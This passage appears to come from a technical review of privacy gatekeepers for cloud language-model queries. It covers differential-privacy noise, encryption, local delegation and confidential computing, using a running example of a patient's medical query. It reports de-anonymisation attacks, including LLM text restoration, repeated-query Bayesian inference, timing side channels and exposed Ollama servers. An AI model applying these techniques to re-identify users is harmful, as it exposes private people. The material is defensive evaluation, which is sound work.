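Meisenbacher and colleagues also gave language models three pairs of original and noisy texts and asked them to restore the other noisy texts. The restored texts were more fluent and usually closer in meaning to the originals, but they contained many invented details. In one email, the writer had talked to Karen about a weekend away. SanText+ at its strictest setting changed the opening to "celebrities to carlito", and GPT-4o mini wrote a version about someone called Carlito. That version correctly kept the class on Saturday and the dinner with David, which the noise had left intact.

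Rewriting the perturbed text with a language model sometimes made its author easier to identify. On the Enron emails altered by SanText+, rewriting with GPT-4o mini raised the success rate of the attacker trained on original texts from 7–8% to 18–22%. On the Yelp reviews, rewriting with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it from 43–46% to 54–58%, while rewriting with GPT-4o mini lowered it to 33–35%.

By the post-processing theorem, rewriting the noisy text can't add information about the original, but it can put the remaining information into a form that a classifier trained on ordinary prose can use. An attacker who holds the noisy text can try both versions and use whichever works better. Rewriting is therefore a defence only if the gatekeeper does it before sending the query and never sends the noisy version.

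Combining rewriting with noise can hide more than noise alone. For Feyisetan and colleagues' method at ε = 1, adding rewriting cut the stronger attacker's success on Yelp reviews from 73.5% to 25.6%. One likely reason is that the rewritten reviews no longer had the same number of words as the originals.

But GPT-4o mini runs in the cloud, so a user who sent it the noisy text would expose that text to another provider. The team also tested two downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, though not on Yelp. On Enron emails with the same noise, both cut the stronger attacker's success from 21% to about 11%, but neither fits on an ordinary laptop. The noise had also left very little of the emails' meaning to rewrite, so a cloud model's answer would not address the user's original question.

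### Several queries about the same number

People often ask about the same fact several times. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this for small businesses that ask a chatbot about prices and costs. One of the disguises they tested replaces the numbers in a query with invented ones in the same order of size. This method has no privacy budget, so no composition rule limits what it reveals over repeated queries.

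Because real firms keep their costs secret, the researchers invented firms with realistic profit margins. Their attacker knew the perturbation method and the typical prices and margins for each type of business, and used Bayes' rule to estimate each firm's margin. An attack counted as successful if the estimate was within five percentage points of the true margin.

After one query, the attacker recovered 25.0% of the margins, little better than someone who knew only the typical figures. After 16 queries, each with a fresh random perturbation, it recovered 59.4%. When the firm reused one perturbation, the share recovered was 29.4 percentage points lower. Each fresh perturbation gives the attacker another independent clue about the same number, so making every query different is less safe than it seems. The attack still gained from extra queries when the numbers themselves drifted by up to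 5%.

If Ruiz mentions the same test result in five turns, the gatekeeper should therefore send the same noisy value each time.

### Why the attacks don't break the guarantee

In the example with four drugs, the provider's belief that the drug was isoniazid rose from 5% to 61%, which multiplies the odds by about 30. The guarantee for the drug name holds even though its budget of 3 allows a factor of only about 20, because most of the increase came from the other words in the query, which have budgets of their own. The noisy drug name by itself raised the belief only from 5% to 6%.

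Tong and colleagues' result is also within the limit. For a group of 20 equally likely words, ε = 4 caps an attacker's success rate at e⁴/(e⁴ + 19), or 74%, so the theorem does not rule out recovering half the words. The cap is higher when some words are more common than others.

A total ε of 208 for a whole review is far too high to stop an attacker from becoming practically certain who wrote it. To keep an attacker who starts with ten equally likely authors less than 20% confident in any one of them, the total would have to be about 0.8. Word-level guarantees also don't cover what a text's length reveals.

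The same calculation in reverse shows that an attacker can name the right author among ten equally likely ones 83% of the time only if the total ε is at least 3.8. The total budget is 208, so much stronger attacks than the known ones may be possible. Likewise, the near-total failure of Pang and colleagues' attack at ε = 4 per word does not guarantee that other attacks would fail, because a 64-word passage at that setting has a total budget of 256.

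### How much depends on the attacker's model

Tong and colleagues' context-free attack doesn't need a language model. With the correct word frequencies, it is the best possible way to guess the original from a single noisy word, so a newer model could improve on it only by using the context. A stronger model could improve the contextual attack, and might exceed the team's estimated maximum success rate of about 52.5%, because that estimate also relies on BERT to model the context.

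The other results depend more on the model, as does Batan Arachchige and colleagues' restoration of randomised characters. In Pang and colleagues' black-box test, recovery at ε = 8 ranged from 4% of identifiers with Llama 2 13B to 29% with Claude 3 Opus. At ε = 4, no model recovered more than 1.5%, which suggests that a better model helps an attacker most when the noise has left some clues. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that their rewriting results changed direction between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they warn that the models may have seen the public Yelp and Enron texts in training.

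These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer studies use much weaker attackers. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) tests word replacement and paraphrasing by training GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model, to rebuild the original queries. Failure by such an old model would be weak evidence that a current one would also fail.

In RAT-Bench, Krčo and colleagues tested TEM, a method that replaces words under metric differential privacy. They found that when the text gave people's details explicitly, 88% of them were still re-identifiable at ε = 11, compared with 99% with no protection.

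*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the benchmark with Malaysian data and a newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Malaysian English, TEM left 62% of people re-identifiable, compared with 96% with no protection. Presidio left 45% re-identifiable and kept more of the original wording than TEM did. TEM's rate was lower than in the original benchmark, but the population, identifiers and texts changed along with the attacker, so the drop doesn't show that the newer model is a weaker attacker.

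Neither benchmark's attacker used TEM's replacement probabilities or trained on noisy examples, so an attacker who did both would probably identify more people.

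## Protecting selected details and keeping others on the device

Adding noise to every word damages a drug name like "isoniazid" as much as a person's name like "Dana Ruiz". Other gatekeepers alter only the details that need protection, using a method suited to each, or do part of the work on the user's device.

### Encrypting names and blurring ages

In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) describe a gatekeeper that divides sensitive details into two groups. With a name or a card number, the cloud model usually needs only something of the same form. With an age or a salary, the answer depends on the size of the number. The program, Preempt, does the following:

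1. A named-entity recogniser marks the sensitive items and labels the type of each.
2. Preempt encrypts names, card numbers, phone numbers and similar items into values of the same format, using a secret key that stays on the device.
3. It adds random noise to ages, sums of money and other numbers whose size matters, so that they satisfy metric differential privacy.
4. When the reply arrives, it decrypts the encrypted values it finds there. It leaves the noisy numbers as they are.

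Step 2 applies format-preserving encryption, which uses a key to turn a Social Security number into another nine-digit number. For example, 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. Ordinary encryption would produce random-looking bytes instead. The device stores only the key, whereas a filter that uses placeholders has to keep a table of every replacement.

Keeping the format of protected details helps the cloud model answer correctly. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-4 31 questions about facts in a supplied text. It answered all of them correctly with format-preserving encryption, but only 71% when ordinary encryption replaced the same details with random strings, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format.

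The method has two side effects. The same key turns the same name into the same false name in every session, so a provider can tell that two queries mention the same person without knowing who it is. Preempt can also "decrypt" something it never encrypted. If the cloud's reply gave Ruiz a poison helpline's number, Preempt might change it into a wrong number unless it checks the original query to see which items it encrypted.

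For a number whose true value is x, Preempt sends the value i with probability proportional to

exp(−ε × |x − i| / 2)

At ε = 1 per year, an age of 43 stays the same about a quarter of the time and changes by about two years on average. To protect a wider range of ages, the user divides ε by the width of the range. For example, setting ε to 0.1 per year makes ages up to ten years apart as hard to distinguish as they are under ordinary LDP with ε = 1. Ruiz's age would then change by about 15 years on average if possible ages run from 1 to 100.

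The unit matters just as much for money. At ε = 1 per dollar, a monthly salary of $12,000 would change by about $2 on average. In one of the paper's examples, Preempt changes that salary to $11,500 before sending a request for a savings plan. An average change of $500 requires an ε of about 0.004 per dollar.

Preempt splits the privacy budget equally among all the numbers of this kind in a query. If a user gives both a monthly and an annual salary, adding noise to each separately would make them contradict each other. The user can supply the rule that the annual salary is 12 times the monthly one, and Preempt then adds noise to the monthly figure and calculates the annual one from the noisy result. This calculation is post-processing, so it uses no extra budget.

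### What Preempt guarantees

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy through a game. An adversary chooses two queries that differ only in the protected items, receives the altered version of one of them, and guesses which one it was. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the adversary's "advantage", which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for certainty. The limit they print is e^(lε) plus a tiny term for the encryption, where l is the largest difference between the protected numbers. This limit is never less than 1, so it doesn't rule out any level of advantage, including certainty.

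Metric differential privacy limits how well an adversary can tell two values apart. At ε = 1 per year, the adversary can tell age 43 from 44 at most 73% of the time, but 43 from 53 up to 99.995% of the time. Encrypted items have no privacy budget, but their protection holds only as long as nobody can break the encryption or steal the key.

Both protections depend on the detector, because any item it misses goes to the cloud as typed. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the guarantee "orthogonal" to detection, because a better detector can replace the current one without changing the proof. In a version published in 2026, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues add a theorem for imperfect detectors, which assumes that the adversary sees the missed items.

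They trained their own detector, a seven-billion-parameter model, to find personal details. In a translation test, it found 97% of the distinct names, ages and sums of money. By the earlier calculation, 46% of queries with 20 such items would still expose at least one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover details outside Preempt's list of types. The researchers deliberately limit the list to items that are sensitive by themselves, and exclude what a reader can infer from context, such as a user's mental health. In Ruiz's query, Preempt would encrypt the name and blur the age, but leave "the only vet in a town of 4,000 in Vermont" unchanged. About four people fit that description by the earlier estimate, and an age off by two years would still help distinguish between them.

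### How well Preempt's queries work

Preempt had little effect on translation quality. When it altered sentences containing names, GPT-4o's German translations scored 0.278 on BLEU, compared with 0.287 for the unaltered sentences. BLEU measures similarity to a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. Translation suits this method unusually well because a false name works as well as a real one, and the device can restore the original afterwards.

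In another test, GPT-4o answered questions about summaries of books and films after Preempt had encrypted the characters' names. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.934 to its answers about the original summaries, compared with about 0.146 for an answer to an unrelated question. The detector found 92% of the characters.

Questions about financial reports were harder because the answers depended on the noisy numbers. The median error in GPT-4o's answers was zero without noise, 2.4% at ε = 2, 4.1% at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 0.1. An error of 4% may be acceptable in a savings plan but not in a tax return.

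Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that Preempt preserves full answer quality for "invariant" queries, which they define as those whose answers don't depend on the protected values or on small changes to them. The theorem therefore nearly follows from the definition, and it doesn't help a user determine whether a particular query is invariant.

### Letting a local model ask the question

Delegation goes further than replacing individual details. A local model reads the query, writes a new request for the cloud model, and uses the reply to answer the user. In PAPILLON (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), the same local model writes both the request and the final answer. It still has the original query when it writes the answer, so it can put the private details back.

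For example, when a user wants a formal email applying for an operations job at a named company in a named city, PAPILLON sends the cloud model a request for an email to "a company" about an operations job, and the local model adapts the result. This works less well when the cloud model needs the private text to do the task. When a user wanted a paraphrase of a message about a customer's clothes, PAPILLON sent a request to paraphrase "the message" without including it. In another case, the user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the cloud model a question about cheap transport.

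The team used an automatic optimiser to improve the local model's instructions. It tried 200 versions on a separate set of queries and favoured those that produced good answers, leaked little and gave the cloud a well-formed request.

The researchers then tested PAPILLON on 237 real queries from people who had agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations. The queries were mostly about job applications, finance and quoted emails. A language model compared PAPILLON's answer with ChatGPT's original answer twice, with the order swapped the second time. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. PAPILLON's answer was at least as good for 85.5% of queries.

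To measure leakage, Li, Raghuram and colleagues had GPT-4o mini redact each query and treated whatever it removed as the list of personal details. A language model then checked which of these details appeared in the request to the cloud. On average, 7.5% of a query's listed details did. This figure doesn't show how many queries leaked nothing, and it excludes details that GPT-4o mini failed to remove. The researchers acknowledge that medical conditions are private but harder to extract.

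They also asked people to check the judgments on 50 examples for each measure. A majority agreed with the leakage score 86% of the time. Agreement on quality was lower, at 65% when the language model had judged the first answer at least as good and 71% when the model had judged it worse.

| Method | Answer at least as good as ChatGPT's original | Listed details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with the full query | 88.2% | 100% |
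| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | none |
| GPT-4o mini with the redacted query | 77.2% | none |

PAPILLON clearly did better than deleting the details. But it beat the local model alone by only four percentage points, or about nine of 237 queries, and it sent some private details to the cloud to do so. With so few queries, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

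The low leakage also depends on the local model. With Mistral Small, which is nearly three times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, PAPILLON leaked 27.4% of the details. It often removed people's names but left nationalities and company names. In a translation test by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, PAPILLON caught 71% of the personal details, compared with 97% for Preempt, though they accept that a better set-up might improve PAPILLON's results.

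### Routing queries by risk

Two designs from 2026 first determine how much of a query to reveal to the cloud. *PRISM*, by Zhan, Shen and colleagues, gives each named item a weight according to its type, adds up the weights, and checks for words such as "I" and "my". A small classifier on the device then picks one of three routes. PRISM sends low-risk queries to the cloud unchanged and answers high-risk ones locally. For those in between, it sends a noisy version, and the cloud returns an outline that the local model uses to write the answer, much as in InferDPT.

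On the middle route, PRISM applies randomised response twice to each flagged item, first to its category (such as place or person) and then to its value. In one example, a request to plan a trip to New York with a friend called Alice becomes a request to plan a trip to Bibury with a friend called Monday.

Zhan and colleagues prove that the category and value of each flagged item together satisfy LDP with a budget of ε₁ + ε₂. The theorem doesn't cover items that the detector misses, the rest of the text, or the choice of route, which also depends on the private query. A query with five flagged items uses five such budgets. They say that a larger ε₁ protects the category more, but a larger ε means less noise and so weaker protection. Their formula leaves the categories of the most sensitive items easiest to see and makes those items' values the most random.

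PRISM's other results come from tests on 160 prompts about medicine, banking, travel and general knowledge. GPT-4o rated its answers 6.88 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.14 for the cloud model alone and 5.09 for the local model alone. PRISM took 7.9 seconds per query, compared with 5.1 for the cloud model alone. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how many private details reached the cloud.

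P2Skill divides a query into smaller tasks and can route each one separately. The local model flags tasks that contain personal information and identifies which of them it can solve itself. It paraphrases most of the other flagged tasks, and a program then searches each paraphrase for fixed patterns, such as those of phone numbers and email addresses. If it finds one, the task stays on the device. Unflagged tasks go to the cloud unchanged. The local model then assembles the final answer.

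Ryu and colleagues state that P2Skill has no formal guarantee, so all the evidence for its privacy comes from tests. They compared it with the other designs on 600 queries from the same collection PAPILLON's developers used. GPT-4o was the cloud model and also judged the answers.

| Method | Local model | Listed details sent word for word | Answer no worse than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | Gemma 4 | none | 87.7% |
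| P2Skill | Gemma 4 | 15.6% | 69.0% |
| PAPILLON | Gemma 4 | 78.8% | 87.0% |
| PAPILLON | Llama 3.2 3B | 26.3% | 24.2% |
| PRISM | Gemma 4 | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Presidio | – | 46.4% | 52.8% |

P2Skill leaked the least of the methods that used the cloud. Before the final test, Ryu and colleagues predicted that it would preserve answer quality more often than the local model alone, but it did so less often, and the difference was statistically significant. A simpler version that answered every query with flagged information locally, and sent the rest to the cloud unchanged, had a better combined score for privacy and quality with both local models they tried. The paraphrasing and reassembly in P2Skill therefore probably lose useful information.

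How well P2Skill protects identifiers also depends on the local model. On PRISM's prompts, it sent none of the 87 listed identifiers to the cloud with Gemma 4 but 66.3% with Llama 3.2. The smaller tasks didn't help Llama much, because it failed to flag many of the names and the pattern checker recognised none of the 87 identifiers.

These comparisons favour local answering because Ryu and colleagues didn't select queries that were too difficult for the local model. But on such queries, the local model is also least able to identify which details the cloud model needs, or to detect that the reply doesn't fit the user's case.

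### Choosing what to do with each detail in Ruiz's query

Ruiz's query contains details that call for different treatment. The table assumes that the gatekeeper finds all of them.

| Choice | What it hides | Cost to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the name | the name, from readers without the account records | none |
| Drop the job, town and state | the description that fits about four people | none |
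| Change "43" to "in my forties" | the exact age | almost none |
| Keep the drug, test result and "last month" | nothing | none |
| Ask only for isoniazid's safety thresholds | the test result, if the question would be the same for any result | the local program has to apply the thresholds |
| Answer the whole query locally | everything, from the provider | depends on the local model |

The job and town are the most important details to remove. Once they and the state are gone, "in my forties" describes tens of millions of Americans. The gatekeeper could then send:

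> I'm in my forties. I started isoniazid last month and my liver enzymes have tripled. Should I stop taking it?

The cloud model can answer this as well as it could answer the original. A thief with only this text would have no obvious way to find Ruiz. But the provider still learns that Ruiz's account asked about isoniazid and liver damage.

Adding noise to the test result would make the query far less useful than removing the town would. Suppose Ruiz had given the result as 187, and the laboratory's upper limit of normal was 40. The thresholds for stopping the drug would then be 120 with symptoms and 200 without. If results could range from 1 to 1,000, and Preempt used a total ε of 1 to make results up to 100 units apart hard to distinguish, its noise would change the number by about 145 units on average. The noisy result could easily fall on the wrong side of either threshold.

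If Ruiz doesn't want the provider to know about the drug, answering locally is the safest choice. The local model would have to know both thresholds, ask about symptoms, and notice that "tripled" is ambiguous, because Ruiz's enzymes could have tripled since the last test and still be below three times the upper limit. On PRISM's prompts, a quarter of which are medical, Gemma 4's answers were no worse than GPT-4o's 94% of the time. This is encouraging, but a general judge might miss an error like misreading "tripled". Ruiz should call the clinic that prescribed the drug in any case.

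One compromise is to ask the cloud only for the thresholds and have the local model compare a result with them, which is easier for it than answering from memory. This still requires deciding which details the answer needs, and *PII-Bench* found that current models have trouble doing so.

### Protected hardware in the cloud

Confidential computing avoids this choice because the cloud model works with the full query. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, which splits the model's work between the provider's ordinary graphics processors and a protected virtual machine that the user controls. The user's text stays in the protected machine, while the graphics processors do the large multiplications that need the model's weights.

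Before each multiplication, the protected machine adds a random mask M to the numbers E that represent the text. The processors multiply the sum by the weights W, and the protected machine subtracts the effect of the mask:

(E + M)W − MW = EW

The result is exactly the same as without the mask, so masking doesn't reduce answer quality. In tests, the masks cut the share of tokens attackers recovered from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

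The 1.34% applies only to the attacks that Huang and colleagues tried. According to their equations, the protected machine builds every mask from a fixed set of rows that the cloud also has, and there are fewer rows than dimensions in the text's representation. The cloud can therefore calculate some unmasked combinations of the numbers in E, and a better attack might use them.

Talaria also assumes that the protected hardware works and that the provider follows the protocol. Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, from their threat model. The user can check the protected machine's software remotely but has to trust the hardware behind that check. Talaria needs the provider's cooperation, whereas a user can install a gatekeeper without it.

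### Leaks on the user's own device

Keeping a query on the device also means trusting the software that runs the local model. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested common programs of this kind by putting a unique code in each prompt and then looking for it. They recovered prompts from the computer's memory after the model had replied, and clearing the memory reduced the traces but didn't remove them all. They also found that some desktop applications saved prompts to disk as readable text.

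In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, one logged-in user could restore another user's saved conversation. The attack worked in all 200 trials. An attacker could also tell from the response time, even over the internet, whether someone had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

The attacks between users matter most when several people share a server, as in a small clinic, or when the server accepts outside connections. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that anyone on the internet could reach 32,723 servers running Ollama, another popular program. If Ruiz's laptop accepts connections only from itself, outsiders can't use these attacks, but another program running under the same account might still read the prompts from memory or disk. If she uses a gatekeeper, that program could also find the key or table that reverses the gatekeeper's edits, which the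 gatekeeper stores with the original query.
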